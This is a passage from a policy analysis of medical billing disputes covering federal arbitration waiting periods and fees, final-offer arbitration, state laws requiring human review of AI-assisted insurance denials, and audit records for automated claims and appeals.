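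Oslo's exchange set its limit at 70 orders per trade, but did not count orders that stayed in the book for at least a second or improved on the best price. *Throttling Hyperactive Robots* (Jørgensen, Skjeltorp and Ødegaard, 2018) found no clear damage to liquidity. The exemptions are a plausible reason, though the three markets differed in other ways. A charge on every appeal could discourage useful filings along with useless ones, as Canada's charge did with orders.

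### A 90-day wait in federal arbitration

Suppose a company wants to dispute 100 new bills a day. If it must wait 90 days before disputing each one, it will still dispute 36,500 bills a year, only later. A delay reduces filings only if some disputes settle, or stop being worth pursuing, in the meantime.

Congress built such a delay into federal arbitration. After an arbitrator decides a dispute, the party that filed it must wait 90 days before filing against the same opponent over the same or a similar service. The two sides are supposed to use the decision to settle similar bills during this cooling-off period. If they don't, the filer then has 30 business days to submit the accumulated disputes, instead of the usual four.

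CMS's *Interim Report on the Cooling Off Period* (2026) found no clear sign that the wait works. Filings rose every year despite it. About 11% of disputes start after a cooling-off period has expired, so those bills did not settle during the wait. The side that did not file, nearly always the insurer, objects to 11% of disputes because the period hasn't ended, and arbitrators reject about 4% of all disputes for that reason. At the 2025 volume, that would be roughly 280,000 objections and 100,000 rejections a year. The rule has therefore added work for arbitrators.

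These figures can't show how many disputes there would have been without the rule, because bills that settle never reach the federal website. There would be 200 filings after a cooling-off period if 1,000 similar bills came up during it and 800 settled, but also if only 200 came up and none settled. The wait also applied to every filer from the start, so there is no comparison group, and CMS acknowledges that it has little insight into negotiations.

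Officials may not have enforced the rule consistently. In a July 2024 letter, *"Cooling-Off Period" Enforcement in the IDR Process*, the National Association of Freestanding Emergency Centers wrote that CMS staff had said in a November 2023 webinar that they were not enforcing the wait during the backlog. If the association's account is right, the growth in filings up to then is poor evidence that the rule doesn't work.

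Both sides dislike the 90-day wait. Providers told CMS that it delays their payments by 90 days or more without changing what insurers pay. Hospitals said it removes the threat of immediate arbitration, which is often their only leverage. They also complained that each new decision starts another 90-day wait. A practice that received a decision every 89 days could never file again over that service with that insurer, and NAFEC reported that its members were receiving decisions daily.

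Large filers have not been locked out. Hoadley and Watts found in *Spending On IDR Process Pushes No Surprises Act Costs...* that Team Health accounted for a fifth of the billed items that arbitrators resolved in 2025. Emergency doctors use only a few codes for most visits, so many of those items probably involved the same service and the same insurer. Either arbitrators apply the rule loosely, or they treat each employer's plan as a separate opponent even when one insurer runs them all. Insurers suspect loose enforcement, and one of their associations accused providers of spreading disputes among arbitrators to hide the overlap. According to CMS, arbitrators have trouble tracking the periods because health plans are hard to tell apart. A planned registry of plans should make that easier.

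A change in waiting periods may soon allow a better test. Under CMS's *Notices* (2026), the wait after a batched dispute, which combines several bills, falls to 30 business days (about six weeks) if negotiations began on or after November 1, 2026. The wait after a single dispute stays at 90 calendar days. Researchers will be able to compare the two, although filers choose whether to batch their bills and other batching rules changed on the same day.

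### Where a delay could help or hurt

The harm from a delay depends on what the claimant is waiting for. If a doctor is owed $400, waiting 90 days costs about $10 at an interest rate of 10%. A large medical group can absorb the delay, but a small practice may need the money for wages. For the patient who needs back surgery, the same wait would mean three more months of pain, so a cooling-off period should not apply to appeals over care she has not yet received.

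A much shorter delay could still be useful. A limit of one resubmission a day would prevent the rapid exchanges between agents that the new data connections will make possible. The first two corrections should be exempt, so that a clinic that forgot a page from the patient's record doesn't lose a day. Urgent requests should also be exempt, and the insurer should remain free to approve a request at any time.

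### How the arbitration fee rose and fell

When federal arbitration opened in 2022, each side paid the government $50 per dispute. Officials raised the fee to $350 for 2023, but a Texas judge struck down the increase that August, ruling that the agencies could not substantially change the fee without first inviting public comment, as the College of American Pathologists reported. The fee went back to $50. Federal Register's *Federal Independent Dispute Resolution (IDR) Process Administrative Fee* (2023), a rule that went through public comment, led to a fee of $115 from January 2024. The fee dropped to $15 on June 11, 2026.

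Filing did not visibly slow when the fee rose sevenfold in 2023, from $50 to $350. Providers and insurers filed 288,810 disputes in the first half of that year, according to MoneyGeek's *Federal Surprise-Billing Arbitration Drew 2.6 Million Disputes in 2025, Far Above Projections*. That is about 48,000 a month, compared with about 24,000 a month in 2022. But the process was still new, and filings might have grown faster if the fee had stayed at $50. Batching also spread the fee over many bills.

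Officials made the 2026 cut to keep arbitration accessible, particularly for small providers. They expected it might also increase the number of disputes, according to Holland & Hart's *Revamp of the No Surprises Act Federal Independent Dispute Resolution Process*. The cut lowers the smallest amount worth contesting from $206 to $88 in the earlier example of a single dispute with an 85% chance of success. The loser still pays the arbitrator's much larger fee, which ranges from $425 to $800 for a single dispute in 2026, according to Hoadley and Watts.

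So far, the lower fee has been followed by at most a small jump in filings. MoneyGeek reports 1,433,289 disputes from January to May 2026, and Hoadley and Watts put the total for the first half of the year at 1.75 million, which leaves about 317,000 for June. The billing company ASP RCM Solutions reports 287,520 for May. June's total was about 10% higher, but June had an extra working day, so the daily rate rose by only about 5%. Filings had already been growing by roughly 4% a month, and the lower fee applied to only the last 20 days of June. Counts from July onward would be a better test, but they are hard to find.

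Arbitrators closed 21% more disputes in that half-year than in the previous six months. They appear to have increased their capacity again, because in May they closed 283,437 disputes, nearly as many as they received.

Even at $115, the fee was small compared with the cost of the work a filing creates. Federal agencies once estimated that the two sides together spend $857 in staff time on each dispute, a figure Hoadley and Watts use in their calculations. Software has probably lowered the filer's part of that cost. The fee is also the same whether or not the dispute is eligible. By the end of May 2026, arbitrators had rejected 1,066,645 of the 6,336,032 disputes filed since 2022, by Holland & Hart's count. A filer now has to prepare a doubtful dispute and pay $15, while the insurer has to investigate it and the arbitrator often checks it without being paid.

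### Limits on batches

A batched dispute can now contain at most 50 bills if its negotiation period began on or after November 1, 2026. Negotiation lasts 30 business days, so the first disputes under the limit cannot arrive before mid-December. CMS adopted the limit so that arbitrators could decide on time and predict their costs, a more modest aim than reducing the number of disputes.

The limit could even raise the official count of disputes. Suppose a company has 10,000 similar bills. With batches of 200, it filed 50 disputes and paid $5,750 in government fees, at $115 each. With batches of 50, it files 200 disputes and pays $3,000 at the new fee of $15 each, or 30 cents a bill. The number of disputes quadruples but the number of bills stays the same, so an evaluation of the 2026 changes should count both.

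Whether large batches are harmful depends on what is in them. If an insurer's software misreads one clause and gives 1,000 patients the same denial, one decision for all of them would be quicker and more consistent than 1,000 separate appeals. Much as in a batch auction, similar cases would get the same answer regardless of who filed first. A large batch is a nuisance when the bills differ and the arbitrator must check whether each one is eligible. A good limit would therefore allow larger batches of identical cases than of mixed ones. CMS has partly done this by requiring the items in a batch to have something in common, such as the same service code or the same patient visit.

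### Who pays under different fees

A fee affects a patient with one claim very differently from a company with 10,000. In this invented example, every claim is worth $200 and software makes filing almost free before any fee. The patient has a 60% chance of winning. The company has 4,000 strong claims, each with an 80% chance, and 6,000 weak ones, each with a 10% chance. Without a fee, the company files all 10,000, because even a weak claim brings in $20 on average.

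| Fee | Patient's average gain | Patient's fee if she loses | Weak claims the company files | Company's total fees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $120 | $0 | 6,000 | $0 |
| $25 for every filing | $95 | $25 | 0 | $100,000 |
| $50 for every loss | $100 | $50 | 0 | $40,000 |
| $50 for every loss after the first five in a year | $120 | $0 | 0 | $39,750 |

All three fees stop the weak claims, but the flat fee also stops small claims that deserve to win. A $30 claim with an 80% chance of winning is worth $24 on average, less than the $25 fee. Under the $50 loser-pays fee, the same claim costs an average of $10 in fees, so it is still worth filing.

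The loser-pays fee has a different drawback, which is that it is riskier for the patient than for the company. If the company files its 4,000 strong claims, it will lose about 800 and can budget for roughly $40,000 in fees. The patient will pay either nothing or $50, and if she has little money, she may give up a claim she would probably have won. Federal standards for external review limit this risk. They let some states charge a patient up to $25, but the state must refund the fee if she wins, waive it if she can't afford it, and charge her no more than $75 in a year. The annual cap protects a seriously ill patient who has to contest many denials.

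A fee that starts after five losses spares the patient and still discourages the company. But it is hard on large filers, because even a company with a good record will pass five losses within days. A regulator could instead charge only for losses above 30% of a company's filings and keep the first five free. The company in the example would then pay nothing for its strong claims. It could also file about 670 weak ones before its losses reached 30%. Beyond that point, each weak claim would add about $30 in fees and bring in $20, so the company would stop filing them.

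Any fee based on a filer's record requires knowing who the filer is, because a company could otherwise spread its losses over hundreds of names. Hoadley and Watts could not measure how many disputes intermediaries handle, because some file under their clients' names. The new federal filing system should help. CMS says that organizations that process disputes must verify their identity to use it, and that the old web forms will largely close after January 15, 2027.

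It is harder to decide whose losses to count when patients appeal through an AI agent. Suppose 10,000 patients each send one appeal through the same app. If losses count against the patients, nobody reaches five, so the app can file every hopeless case for free. If they count against the company behind the app, it has a reason to check each appeal first, but it may turn away people whose cases are uncertain. Charging the company is probably better, because it controls what its software sends. Patients it refuses could still appeal on their own without a fee.

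Loser-pays fees also depend on sound decisions by the people who judge the cases. In federal arbitration, providers win about 85% of decisions, so the arbitrator's fee falls mostly on insurers and does little to discourage filing. A charge on appeals alone would make wrongful denials more profitable, because fewer patients would contest them. A fair system would also charge insurers when independent reviewers overturn too many of their denials.

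### Does choosing between two offers reduce argument?

Arbitrators who can award any amount may split the difference, which rewards each side for starting with an extreme demand. Final-offer arbitration removes that reward, but the two sides' offers won't necessarily converge.

*Equilibrium Strategies for Final-Offer Arbitration* (Brams and Merrill, 1983) shows why the two sides' offers stay apart. Suppose the arbitrator picks the offer closer to the price she thinks is fair, and the two sides can only guess that price. If a doctor raises his offer by $1, he gets $1 more when he wins, which happens half the time if the offers are evenly balanced. But he also becomes slightly less likely to win, and losing costs him the whole gap between the offers. If guesses about the fair price follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, these two effects balance when the gap is σ√(2π), or about 2.5σ.

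If the fair price is probably near $600 with a standard deviation of $100, the best offers are about $475 and $725. If the standard deviation is $200, they are about $350 and $850. The offers are close only when both sides can predict the arbitrator's judgment.

Hoadley and Watts found large differences among federal arbitrators in the last quarter of 2025. One sided with providers in 99.4% of decisions, with a median award of six times the benchmark, while another did so in 54.5%, with a median of 1.6 times. The arbitrators may have received different kinds of cases, but providers get the first say in choosing one, and the arbitrators with the most generous records also received the most work. A provider that can choose a favorable arbitrator has little reason to moderate its offer.

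Providers' winning offers show no sign of moderating. In 2025 their median was about 4.5 times the benchmark, the same as in 2024, while the top tenth started at 17.7 times, up from 12.3. The median winning offer from insurers was only 5% above the benchmark. These figures don't show how far apart the two sides were in each case, but Hoadley and Watts saw no evidence of a ceiling on what providers can request and still win.

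Final-offer arbitration might still work by encouraging settlements that never appear in the data. In an insurance industry survey that Hoadley and Watts cite, providers accepted 76% of first payments, 18% ended in negotiation, and 6% went to arbitration. If those figures are right, three-quarters of the contested payments settled. But the survey comes from the insurers' side, and it can't show whether another form of arbitration would have produced more or fewer settlements. Officials have heard many reports that the parties don't seriously negotiate. Their new rules require the parties to send negotiation notices and replies through the federal website, which should eventually provide independent figures.

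A laboratory experiment gives some reason for doubt. In *An Experimental Comparison of Dispute Rates in Alternative Arbitration Systems*, Ashenfelter, Currie and colleagues (1992) had pairs of people bargain under different arbitration rules, with the arbitrator's idea of a fair award equally uncertain under each. The pairs failed to agree at least as often under final-offer arbitration, where the arbitrator must choose one side's offer, as when the arbitrator could award any amount. When any amount was possible, people settled more often if the award was harder to predict, probably because they disliked the risk, but a company with thousands of disputes has much less to fear from one bad decision.

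Choosing between two offers also doesn't limit how much each side writes, but a page limit would. In the contest model, two sides with AI each spent $250 on 50 units of effort. If the rules capped effort at five units, each would spend $25 and still win half the time, and the arbitrator would have a tenth as much to read. The cap would need exceptions for complicated cases, where a short submission could leave out something important.

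Final-offer arbitration suits prices better than medical decisions. Suppose a doctor bills a visit at level 5, the insurer downcodes it to level 3, and the record supports level 4. An arbitrator who must choose one side's code will choose a wrong one, while an ordinary reviewer could pick level 4.

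## What can human review, shared rules and audit records prevent?

US lawmakers have mostly responded to AI in claims decisions by requiring a person to make or approve each denial. That stops software from refusing care on its own, but hardly any law specifies how closely that person must review the claim. Shared rules and data formats can prevent disputes that start with a missing document, but not disputes over what a patient needs. Audit records could help investigators trace a failure between two agents, but regulators see much less of a claims dispute than of a stock trade.

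### Who must decide a denial

California has one of the strictest laws. It bars software from denying, delaying or changing care based even partly on medical necessity, according to the California Department of Insurance's *Use of Artificial Intelligence, Algorithms and Other Software Tools in Utilization Management* (2025). Only a licensed physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues may make those decisions. The law covers reviews before, during and after treatment, and insurers must open their tools to state inspection.

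Nine states had laws on AI in coverage decisions by April 2026, according to a KFF count that Digital Health Insights reported. The table shows California's law and several 2026 laws from other states. It draws on *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare* (Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan, 2026) and the text of the Indiana General Assembly's *House Enrolled Act No. 1271* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Transparency in Downcoding Act*.

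| State | Takes effect | Main requirement | Who must comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | January 2025 | Only a clinician may deny care as medically unnecessary | Insurers |
| Washington | June 2026 | Only a qualified clinician may deny a request, and insurers must report how many they deny with AI's help | Insurers |
| Maryland | June 2026 | Insurers must report denials every quarter, with the type of service and any use of AI | Insurers |
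| Indiana | July 2026 | A person must check the record before some downcoding, and check claims before submission | Insurers and providers |
| Alabama | October 2026 | Insurers must certify each year that they monitor their AI for accuracy | Insurers |
| Utah | January 2027 | Insurers must disclose AI use, and clinicians must judge denials independently of it | Insurers |
| Georgia | January 2027 | A licensed provider must review and approve AI-assisted denials | Insurers |
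| Illinois | January 2028 | A person must make or review every downcoding decision | Insurers |

Small differences in a law's wording can change who must review a claim and when. In Illinois, software may pick out claims to downcode, but a person must consider what the doctor submitted. If the doctor disputes the result, someone with experience of providing that kind of care must review the medical records. Indiana's act requires only that an employee or contractor of the insurer review the record, and only when the insurer downcodes on grounds of medical necessity. The act doesn't require this reviewer to be a health care professional, although Silverboard and colleagues describe the reviewer as one.

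Before a Medicare Advantage plan issues a medical denial, a professional with a current license and sufficient expertise must review it, under the regulation in FindLaw's *§ 42.422.566 Organization determinations*. AAMC's *CMS Addresses Use of AI by Medicare Advantage Plans* reports that CMS guidance from 2024 also bars algorithms from basing decisions on a large data set instead of the patient's own history. The legal scholar Jennifer Oliva objects that CMS never defined what it means to "use" an algorithm or to "account for" a patient's circumstances, according to The Regulatory Review's *Algorithms Deny Humans Health Care* (2025). The Biden administration proposed further limits on AI in these plans, but the next administration did not adopt them, the American Society of Hematology reported.

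### What these laws leave out

KFF notes that most of the state laws cover decisions about medical necessity and may not apply to administrative denials, such as a refusal because the plan excludes a service. That gap could be large, because few denials of HealthCare.gov claims cite a lack of medical necessity, and the insurer chooses which reason to give.

State laws generally don't apply to self-funded employer plans either, and the Illinois act explicitly exempts them. Federal law entitles members of employer plans to a "full and fair" review, but as of May 2026 no regulation or guidance explained what that means when software does much of the reviewing. The Labor Department sued one large claims administrator, alleging that it automatically denied claims in bulk without judging each patient's need. The case may not have involved AI, and it ended in a settlement that created a fund for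 patients.

The federal government may also weaken the state laws. In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order that restricts state AI regulation and sets up a Justice Department task force to challenge state laws in court. The order cannot override those laws by itself, as the National Health Law Program, an advocacy group, notes in *Federal AI Policy Threatens Prior Authorization Reform*. The administration has since asked Congress to override "cumbersome" state AI laws while preserving states' general powers to prevent fraud and protect consumers. It is unclear whether a rule about who may sign a denial counts as AI regulation or as ordinary insurance law. The National Health Law Program fears that the pressure will lead states to pass weaker laws in the meantime.

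### When review takes 1.2 seconds

Requiring a doctor to sign off on denials doesn't ensure that the doctor reviews each claim. Cigna's PXDX system flags claims in which the diagnosis code doesn't match the treatment code. *Distributing Risk in an Age of AI* (Schwarcz, 2026) cites a 2023 investigation by the news site ProPublica, which reported that Cigna's doctors approved the resulting denials in large batches without opening patient files. Over two months they denied more than 300,000 payment requests, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

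At that pace, all 300,000 reviews would take 100 hours. At five minutes each, they would take 25,000 hours, enough to occupy about 75 doctors full time for the two months.

In a statement quoted by Coronis Health, a billing company, Cigna replied that it uses the technology to check the codes on some of the most common, low-cost procedures against its published policies, and that this helps it pay doctors faster. If a mismatch is only a clerical error, a doctor has no reason to read the patient's file. But Schwarcz argues that an unusual treatment can be right for a particular patient, in which case the mismatch raises a medical question. Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. According to KFF, class actions over insurers' algorithms were still pending as of May 2026.

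A slower review can also fail. Schwarcz cites decades of research finding that people who see a recommendation first are drawn toward it, and that people who supervise automated systems catch fewer errors than they would working alone. Rejecting a recommendation also takes more effort than accepting it, because the reviewer has to find reasons and often write them down. Employers can add to the pressure to accept. The complaint in *Estate of Gene B. Lokken et al* (2023) alleges that UnitedHealth let a program's predictions of how long elderly patients should need care override their doctors' judgment. According to Schwarcz, plaintiffs in one of the suits over this program also allege that employees who departed from its predictions faced discipline or dismissal. No court has ruled on whether these allegations are true.

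Higher volume makes careful review harder to sustain. Ten reviewers each working seven hours a day can spend ten minutes on each of 420 daily denials. If AI agents triple the number of requests and denials triple too, the same reviewers would have just over three minutes for each, and the insurer would still comply with every law in the table.

### Measuring whether anyone is really reviewing

Schwarcz concedes that no institution has yet managed to define meaningful review. A minimum review time encourages reviewers to wait until the time is up. Reviewers who are required to open the file can do so without reading it, and generative AI can write the notes that are supposed to prove they read it.

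The share of recommendations that reviewers reject is also an ambiguous measure of how well they catch errors. Suppose they reject 2% of the software's proposed denials. The software might be wrong 2% of the time, with the reviewers catching every error, or it might be wrong 20% of the time, with the reviewers catching a tenth. An auditor could tell the difference by secretly mixing in 100 proposed denials that independent clinicians had judged to be wrong. Good reviewers would catch nearly all of them, while poor ones would catch about ten.

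Real review also helps by making denials more expensive, much like a filing fee that the insurer pays. If a doctor's time costs $120 an hour, a five-minute review adds $10 to each denial, while a 1.2-second review adds four cents.

Human review can also reduce accuracy. Schwarcz cites a 2024 analysis by Michelle Vaccaro and others to support the point that people working with AI often do worse than the AI alone because they reject correct answers. This is a stronger objection to reviewing every decision than to reviewing only denials. A person who sees only proposed denials can wrongly approve some of those claims, which costs the insurer money, but can't add wrongful denials to those the software proposed.

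### Can a correct denial still be a legal wrong?

Suppose the back surgery patient's plan excludes her operation, and software refuses it in two seconds without anyone reading her doctor's letter. She has lost no money or treatment that her insurer owed her, and in most states she would have no case.

Under ordinary contract law, an insurer that wrongly refuses a claim and loses in court usually pays only what it already owed, so refusing costs it little. "Bad faith" law lets policyholders recover more, but in nearly every state they must first show that the insurer's decision was wrong, however badly it handled the claim. Washington is one of the few exceptions.

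Schwarcz argues that courts should give the process more weight. In his view, a fully automated denial harms the patient even when it is correct, because the insurer treats her as unworthy of anyone's attention, gives her no real chance to be heard, and breaks the promise of support it sold her. He proposes that courts treat heavily automated denials without meaningful human oversight as strong evidence of bad faith. Some states might go further and let patients sue without proving that the denial was wrong.

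Schwarcz relies on a large body of research showing that people accept unfavorable decisions more readily when they consider the process fair. Most of it concerns courts, workplaces, police and similar settings, so applying it to insurance is an inference. Patients might also prefer a correct automated answer today to the same answer from a person in three weeks. He replies to a version of this objection by noting that no insurer seems to advertise cheaper coverage in exchange for fully automated decisions. That is weak evidence of what patients want, since few companies would advertise that trade even if some customers would accept it.

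The proposal's practical value may be that lawsuits would force insurers to hand over records of how their reviewers worked. Class actions would be easier because whether anyone reviewed the software's denials has the same answer for everyone whose claim went through the same system, while whether a patient needed surgery depends on her own case. The proposal would also raise legal costs, which Schwarcz accepts could lead to higher premiums.

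The largest limitation is that state bad-faith law doesn't apply to employer health plans governed by federal law, which cover more than 150 million people. Members of these plans can sue for the benefits they were owed but not for damages over how the plan handled the claim. Schwarcz concludes that only Congress or federal regulators can fill this gap.

### Preventing disputes with shared rules

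Many disputes need no judge or reviewer if both sides know in advance what a request must contain. The federal prior authorization interface, the data connection described earlier, is meant to provide that information. HealthCare.gov plans and many other government-backed plans must offer it from January 2027. When the surgery patient's doctor orders the operation, the clinic's software could look up the insurer's requirements through the interface and find the documents in her record.

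For its system to answer automatically, the insurer must turn its written policy into rules a program can apply. A phrase such as "six months of conservative treatment" has to become a list of treatments and dates, so somebody must decide whether injections count. If the insurer publishes that list, clinics can object to a mistake before it causes a denial. Both sides would also save money on each round of questions they avoid.

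The benefits depend on how many insurers and providers take part. The federal rule does not cover employer plans or drugs, though CMS proposed new rules on prior authorization for drugs in April 2026 (Davis, 2026, *The final course for 2027 Medicare Advantage and Part D policies*). Insurers' requirements can also still differ under a common format. If insurers have four different rules for one operation, the format makes them easier to look up, but the clinic still has to satisfy whichever one applies.

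Some companies want to go further and approve treatment while the patient is still with the doctor. Optum Rx, the UnitedHealth business that manages drug benefits, has tried this with Cleveland Clinic and reported faster approvals, but it has an interest in promoting its system. We can also learn little from a short average wait about difficult cases, which the software may pass to a person. An independent test would compare approval times, wrong approvals, denials and later appeals at similar clinics with and without the system.

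Even perfect data can't settle a disagreement about medical need. Suppose the policy requires six weeks of physiotherapy and the patient has completed two. Both programs get the same facts from her record. Her doctor believes that waiting four more weeks could permanently damage a nerve, while the insurer's doctor thinks the risk is small. A form can include a box for exceptions, but someone still has to judge whether she qualifies.

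### What regulators can see

In markets, records have allowed investigators to identify misconduct that no single order would reveal, such as Michael Coscia's spoofing. In 2012 the SEC ordered exchanges and brokers to build a database called the Consolidated Audit Trail. It tracks each order in US shares and options from placement to cancellation or completion, and links it to the firm and customer behind it.

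Nothing comparable exists for claims. Texas can inspect insurers' automated systems at any time, and about half the states have adopted guidance that lets regulators ask insurers and their vendors for test results. These powers are useful once a regulator suspects a problem. Maryland comes closest to an early warning, because its commissioner receives quarterly figures and can investigate a significant increase in denials. But the faulty rule described earlier, which wrongly denied 20,000 claims a month, would have wrongly denied 60,000 by the end of a quarter.

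Investigators also can't determine the cause of a failure between two systems from one side's totals. Suppose an insurer's denials of back surgery rise from 500 to 1,000 in a quarter. The insurer may have tightened its rule, or a popular tool for preparing requests and appeals may have stopped attaching physiotherapy notes. An investigator could check both explanations quickly if the records showed which software prepared each request and which version of the rule the insurer applied in each denial. Testing the quality of human review would also require a record of what the software recommended, who reviewed it and for how long.

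Federal arbitration is moving in this direction with its new verified accounts. According to CMS, only users in the United States can get one, and a company that files for a clinic needs its own account even if the clinic has none. CMS is also linking some older disputes to the organizations involved. Since September 2026, the system has automatically rejected disputes filed too long after a 90-day cooling-off period. These changes should make it easier to see who files in bulk, but a verified account doesn't show whether a person or an AI agent prepared a dispute, or whether anyone read it.

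A full record of claims would be more sensitive than a record of trades because it would contain diagnoses and treatments. Regulators could reduce the privacy risk by collecting times, codes and software versions while leaving medical notes with the insurer and provider. But federal policy may be moving toward less disclosure. KFF reports that a proposed regulation would remove some transparency standards for health software, including those on AI data sources. Records also help only if someone reads them, and Knight Capital's warning e-mails went unread.

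### Who checks the claimant side's agents?

Of the laws in the table, only Indiana's restricts AI on the claimant side. Providers there may use an automated tool to submit a claim only if a provider, or someone else involved in preparing the claim, reviews it. The act sets no minimum effort for this review, so a billing clerk could approve 1,000 claims as quickly as Cigna's doctors reportedly approved denials. The North Carolina General Assembly's *Limit Use of AI Medicaid/Commercial Insurance* (2025), a bill that Senate committees revised in June 2026, would also limit AI in billing.

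Indiana's review requirement covers claims but not appeals. The act also lets providers appeal similar downcoding decisions in batches "without restriction". Batch appeals make sense when one faulty rule has lowered 1,000 bills, but the act doesn't protect the insurer from an agent that writes 1,000 weak appeals in an hour.

Fraud laws apply to providers who submit false claims, whether or not they use AI. Patients' apps are harder to supervise. The main federal health privacy law generally doesn't apply to technology companies that patients give their records to. If an app cites a made-up medical study or misses the 180-day deadline, the patient may have to rely on general laws against unfair or deceptive business practices.

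Regulators could require a person to read every appeal before it goes out. A patient with one appeal would spend a few minutes on this, and she is best placed to notice that the letter describes the wrong treatment. A company filing 2,000 appeals a day would need about 170 hours a day at five minutes each. The rule would therefore mainly burden bulk filers, but regulators would have as much trouble proving that the company's staff had read the letters as they now have with insurers' doctors.
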